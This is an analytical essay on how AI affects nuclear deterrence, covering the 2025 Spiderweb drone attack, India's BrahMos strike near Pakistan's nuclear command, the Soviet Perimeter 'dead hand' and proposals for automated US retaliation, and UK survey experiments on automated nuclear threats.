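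Better software might still pick out a disguised launcher by its behaviour, such as its routes, its escorts or the places where it stops. To keep the disguise, crews would have to drive nuclear missiles among civilian traffic without visible guards, which few governments would want. Governments could instead keep launchers in tunnels, where rock hides and protects them, although accurate weapons might block the entrances. In a November 2025 interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment scholars list tunnels along with camouflage, decoys, movement at night and attacks on satellites. Moving at night helps little against radar, but attacking satellites or jamming their radars could help a great deal, because the whole search depends on them. The scholars say submarines are hard to target because the ocean is large and noisy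 and an attacker would need to find every boat at the same time. They also say that AI's power to confer global dominance will remain limited as long as states can retaliate.

Other objections concern the software. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argue, according to a summary in War on the Rocks, that too few images of nuclear launchers exist to train a program to distinguish them from commercial trucks. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force test, reported in 2021, of a target-recognition program trained on images of a single missile taken at an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its stated confidence was 90 per cent. Researchers have also fooled recognition programs by making tiny changes to images, sometimes without access to the programs' code or training data.

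Some of these weaknesses will probably shrink. Image recognition has improved since 2021, and developers can add simulated pictures of launchers from every angle to the training data, but they can't simulate a deception they haven't thought of. In 1991 the American Patriot missile defence system failed at first because incoming Scuds broke up in flight and it couldn't handle the debris. Engineers fixed the problem with eleven software changes, which they could make because Iraq kept firing for weeks. But an attacker who attempts a disarming nuclear strike can't count on a second try.

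On the public evidence, a disarming strike against Russia or China is still not feasible. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Introduction*, write that AI surveillance and autonomous swarms put mobile missiles and submarines at "some additional risk", which is about right. Small arsenals are in more danger. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, it has a 0.6 per cent chance of destroying all of 100 launchers but a 60 per cent chance of destroying all of ten. Lieber and Press expect the gap between strong and weak nuclear states to widen for similar reasons. Fetter and Sankaran think that a capable state should be able to defeat persistent tracking by hiding and deception, but they doubt that governments will trust these measures enough to refrain from acquiring more nuclear weapons.

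## Two 2025 strikes on nuclear-linked targets

Air bases and the bombers parked on them are easier to target than mobile launchers, which an attacker must first find. In 2025 two countries struck such targets with conventional weapons. On 10 May India fired cruise missiles at Nur Khan, a Pakistani air base close to the country's nuclear command. On 1 June Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian bombers that can carry nuclear missiles. Pakistan and Russia both have nuclear weapons, but neither used them in response.

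### How the drones reached the bombers

The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU, or SBU from its Ukrainian initials) spent about 18 months preparing the June attack, which most English-language accounts call Spiderweb. Vasyl Maliuk, who led the agency, described the logistics in the SSU's *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence*. Agents set up a haulage company in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and rented premises near the local office of the FSB, Russia's security service. They bought five trucks and hired drivers, who carried ordinary freight to make the business look real. The drones travelled in wooden cabins whose batteries and solar panels could keep them charged at 40 degrees below zero.

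The agents had left Russia by the time the drivers set out for the airfields. The drivers, who didn't know what they were carrying, parked at filling stations and by the roadside near the bases. Operators opened the cabin roofs remotely and the drones flew out. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of drones smuggled in at about 150 and the number launched at 117. The flights were so short that Russian air defences had almost no time to react.

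These were small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer using live video from an onboard camera. Each carried two 800-gram charges, meant to burn through an aircraft's skin and explode inside. In *Cobweb architect details how Ukraine’s drone strike began as a Moscow mission*, Valeriy Borovyk, whose company made the drones, told Stezhensky that the original plan was to attack in Moscow, with pilots flying the drones out of windows.

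The drones struck four bases: Olenya in the Arctic, Belaya in Siberia, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in western Russia. A fifth group never reached Ukrainka, a bomber base in the Far East, because its munitions exploded on the way, according to *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by the defence intelligence company Janes.

### What the pilots and the software did

A small computer on each drone sent the camera's picture through a modem and Russia's mobile phone network to a pilot, probably in Ukraine, whose commands came back the same way. The link's noticeable delay would make a drone hard to fly by hand, so an open-source autopilot called ArduPilot kept it stable between commands. ArduPilot could also fly it along a route of preset points. Scripps News reconstructed the flights slightly differently, with the trucks relaying the radio signals. In its account, the autopilot flew each drone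 to the base, and a pilot took over again near the target and steered it into a bomber's fuel tank. Janes also thinks pilots probably flew the last part by hand.

The pilots received their targets before the attack. In UNN's *Head of the SBU revealed some details*, Maliuk recalled that they arrived at the control point at five in the morning, handed over their phones, and each received a specific aircraft to attack and a model of the terrain with the route to fly. *Ukraine Attack the Spider’s Web Still Needs Humans*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, adds that planners had marked the weakest parts of each aircraft type, such as fuel tanks and missile mountings.

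The best evidence about lost connections is a short statement that the SSU published on 4 June. The SSU said that some drones lost their signal and "switched to a pre-planned route using AI", and that the warhead activated automatically when the drone reached its specific target. This could mean that a drone flew to the place where planners expected a bomber to stand and exploded on contact, which requires little more than an autopilot and a fuse. It could also mean that the drone used its camera to find the aircraft.

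Many reports assume that camera-based software guided Ukraine's drones at the end of their flight, because of a story about museum aircraft. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* traces the story to the outlet Clash Report, which said that Ukraine had trained targeting software on Soviet bombers displayed at a museum in Poltava. CSIS considers it likely that a recognition program learned the aircraft's shapes and weak points this way, but says that nobody has publicly confirmed any autonomous strikes. CEPA found no direct evidence that such software guided the drones at the end. Ukrainian planners may have studied the museum's aircraft only to brief the pilots.

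The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), published the day after the attack, cites a Ukrainian developer who called machine vision for front-line drones "raw". He said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. A parked bomber with a 50-metre wingspan is a much easier target than a moving vehicle, so recognition software could have worked at Olenya or Belaya. But Su and colleagues list strategic bombers among the targets of Ukraine's "AI-guided" drones, which is more definite than the public evidence allows.

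### How many aircraft Russia lost

Ukraine says that it hit 41 aircraft, about a third of Russia's strategic aviation, and that most were beyond repair. In Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025), American officials estimated that up to 20 were hit and around 10 destroyed. Janes compared the attack videos with satellite images and counted 12 aircraft destroyed (seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one transport aircraft), two damaged and eight possibly damaged. By that count, Ukraine launched about eight drones for each aircraft destroyed or damaged, or about five if the possibly damaged aircraft are included. The independent figures are more credible than Ukraine's because burnt-out bombers are easy to see in satellite images.

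Later evidence supports the count of seven Tu-95MS. The Insider's *Less than half of Russia’s prewar fleet of Tu-95MS strategic bombers* (2026) reports an analysis by AviVector, a Ukrainian group that examines satellite images. Of the 55 Tu-95MS that Russia had in February 2022, only 24 could still fly missions in October 2026. Spiderweb destroyed seven, Ukrainian drones destroyed two more that had no propellers at Engels air base in the summer of 2026, and one crashed in training. Another two are damaged, and the remaining 19 are inactive or withdrawn. Drones therefore account for fewer than half of the 31 bombers that could no longer fly missions.

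Russia has moved almost the whole fleet to Ukrainka, about 6,000 km from the Ukrainian border, where 22 of the 24 usable aircraft are now. They are safer from Ukraine there, but not entirely safe, since Ukrainka was the fifth target of Spiderweb. Keeping nearly all of them at one airfield also makes them more vulnerable to a nuclear rival with long-range missiles, unless Russia disperses them in time.

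As a counterforce strike, Spiderweb achieved little. Most of Russia's ability to retaliate rests on land-based and submarine nuclear missiles, which the attack didn't touch. Ukraine also had an ordinary military reason to attack the bombers, which launch conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities. One video that Janes studied shows a drone flying beneath a conventional Kh-101 cruise missile mounted under a bomber's wing. The same bomber can carry the Kh-102, the missile's nuclear version, so Ukraine could not destroy the conventional threat without also destroying part of Russia's nuclear force.

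### The warning radars and Russia's nuclear doctrine

This excuse is weaker for early-warning radars, which detect nuclear missiles and are not used to bomb targets. Ukrainian drones damaged such radar sites in Russia in 2024 and 2025, according to Su and colleagues. In the best-known attack, in May 2024, drones hit a radar near Armavir in southern Russia. Ukraine may have worried that the radars could also detect its own missiles.

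Losing a warning radar can do more harm than losing one bomber from a fleet of 55, because each radar covers its own part of the sky. If a radar fails, officers have one fewer source for checking a satellite alarm, and a state that might launch on warning badly needs that check. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) describes a similar danger, a "catalytic" war that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. The paper mostly considers deliberate provocation, such as a cyberattack on warning systems, but a Ukrainian strike could start such a war unintentionally if it damaged a radar and Russian officers then misread something the United States did.

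Russia's nuclear doctrine, formally titled *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence*, covers such attacks fairly directly. President Vladimir Putin approved the current version on 19 November 2024. One of its conditions for possible nuclear use is enemy action, nuclear or not, against critically important state or military sites, if disabling those sites would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. This condition was already in the 2020 version.

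The 2024 version changed related rules. Russia may now consider nuclear use when it has reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and are crossing its border. It may also consider nuclear use in response to conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that critically threatens their sovereignty or territorial integrity, whereas the 2020 text required a threat to the Russian state's existence. If a nuclear-armed state supports a non-nuclear attacker, Russia treats the two as attacking jointly, which is clearly relevant to Ukraine and its Western suppliers.

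Spiderweb fits these conditions poorly. The drones took off inside Russia, so they did not cross the border in flight, and the loss of 11 bombers did not prevent Russia from retaliating. The radar strikes fit better, because warning radars help Russia respond before incoming missiles land, though one damaged radar arguably would not disrupt the response as a whole. The doctrine does not specify how many radars or bombers must be hit for the condition to apply, and it permits nuclear use without requiring it, leaving the decision to the president. This vagueness probably helps deter attacks, but it also left Ukrainian planners to guess how far they could go without risking a nuclear response.

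### The missile at Nur Khan

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 after India launched Operation Sindoor, a campaign of strikes on targets in Pakistan. The Nur Khan base, in the garrison city of Rawalpindi, was one of 11 military installations that India targeted, according to The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025). India hit the base with the BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile it developed with Russia. Su and colleagues note that the base is near Pakistan's nuclear command-and-control centres, and that this raised fears that the fighting could become nuclear.

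In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, told the journalist Hamid Mir that the government had had very little time to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear payload. Business Today's *When India fired BrahMos at Nur Khan* (2025) quotes him as saying "just 30-45 seconds", but The Week's translation says only that the military had "seconds". Sanaullah, a politician and former interior minister, had an interest in presenting India as reckless. No Pakistani officer or technical record has publicly confirmed the 30-45 second figure.

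The figure of 30 to 45 seconds is plausible as the time left once Pakistan recognised the threat, but not as the missile's whole flight time. A BrahMos covers a little under one kilometre per second, so it would fly only the last 30 or 40 km in that time. A flight of 300 km takes more than five minutes. A few extra minutes would not have answered the question Sanaullah described, because radar can't show what kind of warhead a missile carries. Pakistani officers could only have inferred it from circumstances such as the number of missiles, their targets and what India had fired in the preceding days.

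India classes the BrahMos as a conventional weapon. In *Crisis by Confusion*, published by the Pakistani research centre CISS, the retired brigadier Zahir Kazmi disputes this. He argues that the missile's payload of 200 to 300 kg could accommodate a compact nuclear warhead. He adds that India has assigned at least 42 of the fighters modified to carry the missile to the command that controls its nuclear weapons. Kazmi advises the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, so he is not neutral, but his view is useful evidence of how people near Pakistan's nuclear command may see an incoming BrahMos.

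Very little evidence supports the claim that AI guided these missiles. Su and colleagues write that India fired BrahMos missiles "integrated with AI-based guidance and target-recognition systems", citing Kazmi's essay. Kazmi writes that upgrades such as automated target recognition are "reportedly being explored", without saying who reported it. He then asks what would follow if the missile already had such software, but in his conclusion he writes that the BrahMos has "AI-enhanced guidance". Neither text documents AI in the missiles that India fired in May 2025, and a missile aimed at a known, fixed base wouldn't need it.

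### Who controlled the attacks

People chose the targets in both cases. In the Ukrainian attack, planners assigned individual aircraft as targets, and the pilots who kept their connection could see what they were about to hit. This is the highest of Amoroso and Tamburrini's five levels of control, in which a human selects the target and initiates the attack. Indian planners selected a base they could study for years. It isn't publicly known who approved that choice, or whether they discussed how close the base was to the nuclear command.

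The drones that lost their signal are harder to classify. A drone would be an autonomous weapon only if it searched for the shape of a Tu-95. It could then still have hit a bomber that had moved, but its software might have picked a different aircraft from the one the planners assigned. If the drone instead flew to a fixed position, a human had chosen the target, but the drone would have struck whatever stood there, even a fuel truck if the bomber had moved.

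The Ukrainian drones carried 1.6 kg of explosive, had short range and took off next to the airfields, so even one with a serious navigation error could not have attacked a missile base in another region. A BrahMos does far more damage, but India could limit the attack by its choice of coordinates. These limits did not address the nuclear danger. The bombers were part of Russia's nuclear force however small the warheads used against them, and Pakistani officers could not tell from the precise targeting what the missile carried.

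A Ukrainian pilot could turn the drone away as long as the video link worked. Once the link failed, apparently nobody could stop the drone. Kazmi describes the BrahMos as "fire-and-forget", which suggests that the Indian crews couldn't recall it either. The decision to launch matters more when a weapon can't be recalled, as the earlier comparison of weapons showed.

Responsibility is clearest in the Ukrainian case. The SSU announced that President Volodymyr Zelensky had personally supervised the operation and that Maliuk had carried it out. India's government likewise acknowledged Operation Sindoor. In March 2022, however, a BrahMos missile flew from India into Pakistan and crashed about 124 km inside the country. India called it an accident, blamed a technical malfunction and human error, and dismissed three officers. Kazmi doubts that explanation, but if it is true, a missile crossed into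 a nuclear-armed state without anyone having decided to attack.

Humans controlled both of the 2025 attacks reasonably well by the standards of the debate on autonomous weapons, except for the drones that lost their links. That did little for the people under attack. An Indian commander's careful approval of a target doesn't help an officer in Rawalpindi who has seconds to assess the missile. Human control can prevent unintended attacks, but an intended attack can also start a nuclear war.

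### How much the absence of nuclear use proves

An optimist could read these events as evidence that nuclear deterrence survives conventional attacks on nuclear-linked targets. After Spiderweb, Putin told President Donald Trump that Moscow would have to respond, StratNews Global reported, but Russia's response was not nuclear. Ukraine kept attacking, and in 2026 its long-range drones hit two more bombers at Engels within about six weeks, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Knocks Out Two of Russia’s Irreplaceable Tu-95 Strategic Bombers*. Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on the day of the Nur Khan strike.

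These cases show that a conventional hit on part of a nuclear force does not always bring a nuclear reply. They also count against Kazmi's suggestion that a rational Pakistan might have to answer an incoming BrahMos with nuclear weapons at once to protect its retaliatory forces. If those forces can survive a single warhead, Pakistan loses little by waiting to see whether the warhead is nuclear. Waiting becomes dangerous if the missile might kill the leaders or cut the communications that retaliation depends on, so the location of Nur Khan matters more than the damage to the base.

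Two attacks without nuclear use are very weak statistical evidence that such attacks are safe. If each had carried a 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, both would still have passed without it 81 per cent of the time. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, two uneventful attacks rule out only a risk above about 78 per cent per attack, and ten would rule out a risk above 26 per cent. The radar strikes, the attacks on Engels and the 2022 accident could be added to the list, but most of them come from a single war with the same leaders, so they are far from independent. Even a small risk accumulates over repeated attacks. At 1 per cent per attack, the chance of at least one nuclear use in fifty attacks is about 40 per cent.

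The selection of cases is a bigger problem than their small number, because states tend to carry out attacks they expect to get away with. Ukraine destroyed a minority of one part of Russia's nuclear force, slowly enough for Russia to see that the rest was intact. India struck an air base during a conventional campaign and, as far as is known, did not try to destroy Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Neither case resembles a disarming strike, in which the victim would expect that within the hour it could no longer retaliate. The optimistic reading therefore holds for limited attacks that leave retaliation possible, but the two cases provide almost no evidence about larger ones.

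A strike that causes no nuclear response can still change how the victim prepares for the next one. Su and colleagues think the 30 to 45 seconds cited by Sanaullah give Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI so that it can react faster. Kazmi wants Pakistan to develop systems that match India's. He also proposes that both countries keep units under nuclear command out of conventional operations, and points to the Army Rocket Force, a separate command for conventional missiles that Pakistan announced in August 2025. This separation would help only if the other side believed it, because a BrahMos from a nuclear unit looks the same on radar as one from an ordinary regiment.

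## The Soviet Perimeter system and automatic retaliation

A state can't retaliate with the missiles that survive an attack if nobody is left to order their launch, or if the order can't reach them. Strategists call an attack on a state's leaders and their communications "decapitation". In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, better known in the West as Dead Hand, to get a launch order to its missiles even after such an attack.

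### Why a threatened state might automate its reply

The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) describes a 1972 exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American first strike would kill 80 million citizens and destroy 85 per cent of the country's industrial capacity. A general who was present recalled that Leonid Brezhnev trembled when someone asked him to push a button, and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. The story comes from a 1995 study by a Pentagon contractor. According to History News Network's summary, the study found that US analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of a first strike. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that some senior officials still feared one in 1983.

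A government with this fear can launch on warning, but then it has to decide within minutes based on sensor data. It can authorize officers to launch if they lose contact with the capital, but then more people can start a nuclear war. Or it can build a machine that waits for nuclear explosions on its territory, which are much better evidence of an attack than radar signals.

Perimeter could make leaders more patient, because a leader who receives an ambiguous warning can switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation will follow if the warning turns out to be true. Thompson (2009) interviewed Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, for the Wired article *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*. In a passage of the article that WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes, Yarynich and another Russian source, Zheleznyakov, said that the system was meant to prevent a premature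 launch in a crisis, or "to cool down all these hotheads". Moscow's secrecy about Perimeter supports their account, because Moscow would have needed to announce a system meant mainly to frighten Washington.

### From activation to launch

The earliest detailed account in English is Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article by a former Brookings Institution expert on nuclear command. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and a hobbyist radio site, HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, describe the sensors and the bunker more fully. Together they give this sequence:

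1. **Activation.** The General Staff, the highest military body, sends a message to a special radio station. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles. Until it arrives, the station can't launch anything.
2. **Detection.** Sensors for radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. **The link check.** If the sensors detect an explosion, the system checks whether it still has a connection to the General Staff. If it does, and 15 minutes to an hour pass without further signs of attack, it assumes that someone is alive to give orders and shuts down.
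4. **Transfer.** If the connection is dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. **Launch.** A buried low-frequency antenna transmits the order to sites up to 600 miles away, where rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads record it and take off. During a flight of about 30 minutes they broadcast the launch signal to the nuclear missiles below.

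The missiles then fire without any action by their own crews. According to Blair, this applied even to the mobile missiles on trucks.

US intelligence observed a test of the system on 13 November 1984 but at first noticed nothing unusual about the two Soviet missiles, which were fired 40 minutes apart. In the test, the General Staff sent the activation message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to the radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to an SS-20 rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The SS-20 flew to within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18 missile there, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). Yarynich then moved to a General Staff think tank, where he used computer models to show that the command system was more vulnerable than the missiles.

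### Whether anyone in the bunker could refuse

The accounts disagree about the fourth step. Schwartz and Horowitz call the system "semi-autonomous" because an official in the bunker receives the authority to launch. In Blair's version, a small team has to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and everything else is automatic. The version in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) has neither a bunker crew nor explosion sensors, and loss of contact with the leadership is enough to launch the command rockets.

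Blair's account of the hardware deserves the most weight because he spoke to the designers. It is compatible with the bunker story, since officers who turn keys are carrying out mechanical procedures even if they formally hold launch authority. The accounts don't establish whether the officers had orders to launch whenever the conditions were met or were free to refuse. If they were free to refuse, Perimeter resembles the third of Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels of control, at which a program proposes and a human must approve. If they had to launch, it is close to the fifth, at which a program acts on instructions humans gave beforehand.

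Even an officer free to refuse would have known little, perhaps only that the sensors had detected an explosion and that the line to Moscow was dead. The officer would have been much like the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on, but could also have considered things no sensor measured, such as whether there had been a crisis that might lead to war.

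All the fuller accounts agree that people had to activate the system first. That was a real decision, but they would have had to make it before they knew whether, when or how an attack would come.

Evidence of Perimeter's present condition is thin and supports little more than Schwartz and Horowitz's statement that the system may still be active in some form. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still existed and was on "combat duty". Viktor Yesin, who commanded those forces in the 1990s, later said that it was functioning and had even been improved. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* points out that he did not explain what he meant by either word.

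Yesin added that when Perimeter works, Russia will have little left, because it can launch only the missiles that survive the first attack. A dead hand protects the launch order but not the missiles, so a state that fears a counterforce strike still needs launchers or submarines that an attacker can't find.

### The case for an American dead hand

The United States also prepared for a decapitation strike. According to Blair, some US commanders had authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He presumed in 1993 that these arrangements were still in effect. The conditions for retaliation were much like Perimeter's, but a person would have judged whether they were met.

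Two American defence analysts, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), argue for going further in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, starting from what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States. A land-based ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. An engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might leave six minutes. They worry that the president could soon have too little time to understand an attack, choose a response and transmit the order.

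They propose that the president choose the responses in advance. Software would then detect an attack, work out which response fits it and direct the forces. As they note, this goes beyond a dead man's switch, because the system would assess the attack and select the response.

Under the procedure in their 2024 article, the president and advisers would go through a range of possible first strikes soon after the election and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the option closest to that earlier choice, and the president would still have to order it. In automatic mode, the system would match the attack to the closest option and authorise the response itself. During a crisis, a president could switch from manual to automatic and tell the adversary, in the hope of encouraging restraint.

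Lowther and McGiffin have a point about preparation. The president may have less than ten minutes to decide, and they write that presidents don't take part in the exercises that rehearse such a decision. But practice and the manual mode would both help with that, and neither requires automatic launch.

They also think Perimeter worked as a deterrent. They write that Washington, once it learned of the system, signaled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. That would be good evidence for their proposal if Perimeter was the reason, but Washington also had an obvious interest in keeping alive someone in Moscow who could end a war.

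### False triggers and the loss of the option to stop

Any automatic system can fire by mistake. RAND, an American research organisation, examined three ways an inadvertent nuclear conflict could begin, including Perimeter falsely indicating an attack. Perimeter's designers reduced this danger by requiring several conditions to be met at once. For example, if the sensors had a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting a nuclear explosion during a crisis, and the link to the leadership had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance of both would be 1 in 100,000, provided the two faults were unrelated.

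A heavy conventional strike on a command bunker would shake the ground, raise the air pressure and cut the communications link at the same time. Only the radiation sensors would then show that the explosion wasn't nuclear, and they might not if the strike had also hit a reactor or a store of warheads. A conventional counterforce strike is therefore one of the more likely ways to set off a dead hand by mistake.

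Lowther and McGiffin propose a similar safeguard. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree before the system passed on an assessment, and a human would step in if they disagreed. They also want to keep the current American practice of confirming a missile launch with two kinds of sensor, infrared satellites and radar. But algorithms that receive the same corrupted data may well make the same mistake. If the algorithms disagree, a human has to decide within the few minutes that Lowther and McGiffin consider too short for a human decision.

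*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien 2019), the most detailed reply to their first article, disputes both the threat and the remedy. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than a ballistic missile but slower on a long flight, so it gives leaders more time. The nuclear-powered torpedo Poseidon could destroy a port but would have trouble getting near Washington, let alone the headquarters of US Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast are a real danger to the capital, but an old one, since potentially dozens of submarines could have fired them during the Cold War.

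O'Brien's stronger objection is that the system might not have reliable data. Lowther and McGiffin mention the program that mastered the board game Go, though they acknowledge that software can't learn about nuclear war by playing it over and over. O'Brien points out that a Go program always knows where the pieces are. In a crisis, an adversary has strong reason to feed false information to American sensors, and once fighting starts it may destroy the sensors and communications lines. A system that treats missing data as a sign of attack could start a war by mistake, while one that tolerates missing data might not respond to the surprise attack it was built to answer. O'Brien concedes that human commanders would face the same problem, but he sees no sign that a computer would handle it better.

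He doesn't object to AI that sorts intelligence. In 1962 American analysts had photographs of the Soviet ship *Aleksandrovsk* loading at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. They didn't connect the photographs until January 1963, months after the United States had planned to bomb and invade the island. Software that made the connection in time would have been extremely useful, and a person would still have decided how to respond. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, a speaker who favoured AI in "just about the entire NC3 system" likewise excluded automated authority to release nuclear weapons.

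Automatic mode also takes away the chance to reconsider. Lowther and McGiffin say that their design gives AI no decision-making authority because the president has already chosen the responses. But the president chose those responses for imagined attacks, and the software would decide whether the real one was similar enough. Suppose a president has planned responses to two attacks, one on every missile silo and one on a city with a single warhead, and three missiles then hit warning radars. The closest planned response might be far too large. A president deciding at the time could ask whether the launch was an accident, wait for damage reports or take a call from the other side.

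Survivable forces reduce the need for such speed. If enough submarines are safe at sea, the United States can retaliate hours or days after an attack, so the six-minute deadline matters mainly for missiles in silos and for the leaders. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, back-up communications and in-flight refuelling for the president's aircraft. He also mentions letters of last resort, in which British prime ministers tell submarine commanders what to do if the government has been destroyed.

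Lowther and McGiffin also consider alternatives to a dead hand. The United States could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming, or place weapons close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure and push them towards arms control. It could also build a stronger second-strike force, but they object that this would require missiles on roads and railways, a costly change of plan, and would mean accepting the deaths of many Americans in an enemy first strike. The objection about deaths also applies to a dead hand, because automatic retaliation would not stop warheads already in flight. A dead hand could save lives only by deterring the attack, which survivable submarines also do.

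The argument for automation is stronger for a state that can't rely on its submarines. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* presents the view that Russia needs an automated chain of command and the United States doesn't. That seems a reasonable description of their different fears, given how closely the Americans trailed Soviet submarines in the Cold War, but Russia's fears don't make its system any less likely to misfire.

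### Automation as a way to make threats credible

Perimeter was for retaliation, but a state could also use automation to get its way in a dispute. A threat of nuclear attack against a nuclear-armed country is normally hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. In the same way, a leader who hands the launch decision to a computer may seem more likely to carry out a threat, because the computer would not take retaliation into account unless someone had programmed it to.

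No government is known to have made such a threat, so the researchers tested the idea with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data. In the scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin is still in power and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. The researchers chose Russia partly because, unlike some other nuclear powers, it had not publicly committed to human control.

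Eight hundred UK citizens took part in the first study in September 2023. About half read that Putin would make the final decision. The others read that a computer would make the final decision, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its warning sensors detected NATO launching missiles or deploying strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order, and in the automated version they also confirmed that the system was switched on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the red line, and said how much they would support crossing it.

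Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and of an accidental launch by over 13 points. It also increased opposition to crossing the line. When the threat was automated, 20 per cent of participants were strongly opposed, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept the decision. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping British nuclear weapons, but found no significant effect on any of these. They think an explicit nuclear threat pushes those opinions close to their limits even without automation.

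*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, shows the effect of making the threat explicit. All 800 participants first read a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, after which 35 per cent thought nuclear use more likely than not if NATO crossed the line. After an explicit threat, automated or not, that share rose to 56 per cent, and support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

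The second study, with about 1,060 citizens in February 2024, was a harder test because it left out the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, since a real system might well include an override. Automation again made nuclear use seem more likely. Participants were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. These two results are compatible. If someone thinks a nuclear attack would be three times as bad as defending Estonia would be good, they should support crossing the line as long as the chance of an attack is below 25 per cent. A rise from 5 to 17 per cent makes the threat much more believable without changing their answer, while a rise from 20 to 32 per cent reverses it.

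### The mixed result among members of parliament

In October 2024 the polling company YouGov presented the scenario to 117 members of parliament (MPs). Because the sample was small, each MP read both the automated and the non-automated threat, in random order. Both threats used the milder wording of the second study.

| MPs' answers | Putin decides | Automated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 38.5% | 39.1% | 0.56 points, not significant |
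| Opposition to crossing the line (7-point scale) | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.18, significant |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | 26.3% | 28.2% | 1.61 points, not significant |

The MPs did not find the automated threat noticeably more believable, yet they were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody can bargain with, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. They may also have thought they could more easily justify to voters a decision to back down if the threat was unprecedented.

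The explanation based on uncertainty needs an extra assumption. However unsure an MP is, the expected loss stays the same if the MP's best estimate stays at 39 per cent. Uncertainty changes the decision only if the MP dislikes not knowing the odds, as many people do, or expects a nuclear exchange with a computer to be harder to stop and therefore worse. The explanation about voters is simpler, but the published results don't test it directly.

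Chance may also have played a part. Nine points among 117 MPs is a net change of ten or eleven people, and a result this strong would appear about one time in fifty if automation made no difference. The theory was that people back down because automation makes a threat more believable. Only the first study, which had the strongest wording, found both effects. The second study clearly supported only the claim that automation makes threats more believable, and the MPs' answers clearly supported only the claim that people back down. The experiments therefore offer some support for the theory but don't establish it.

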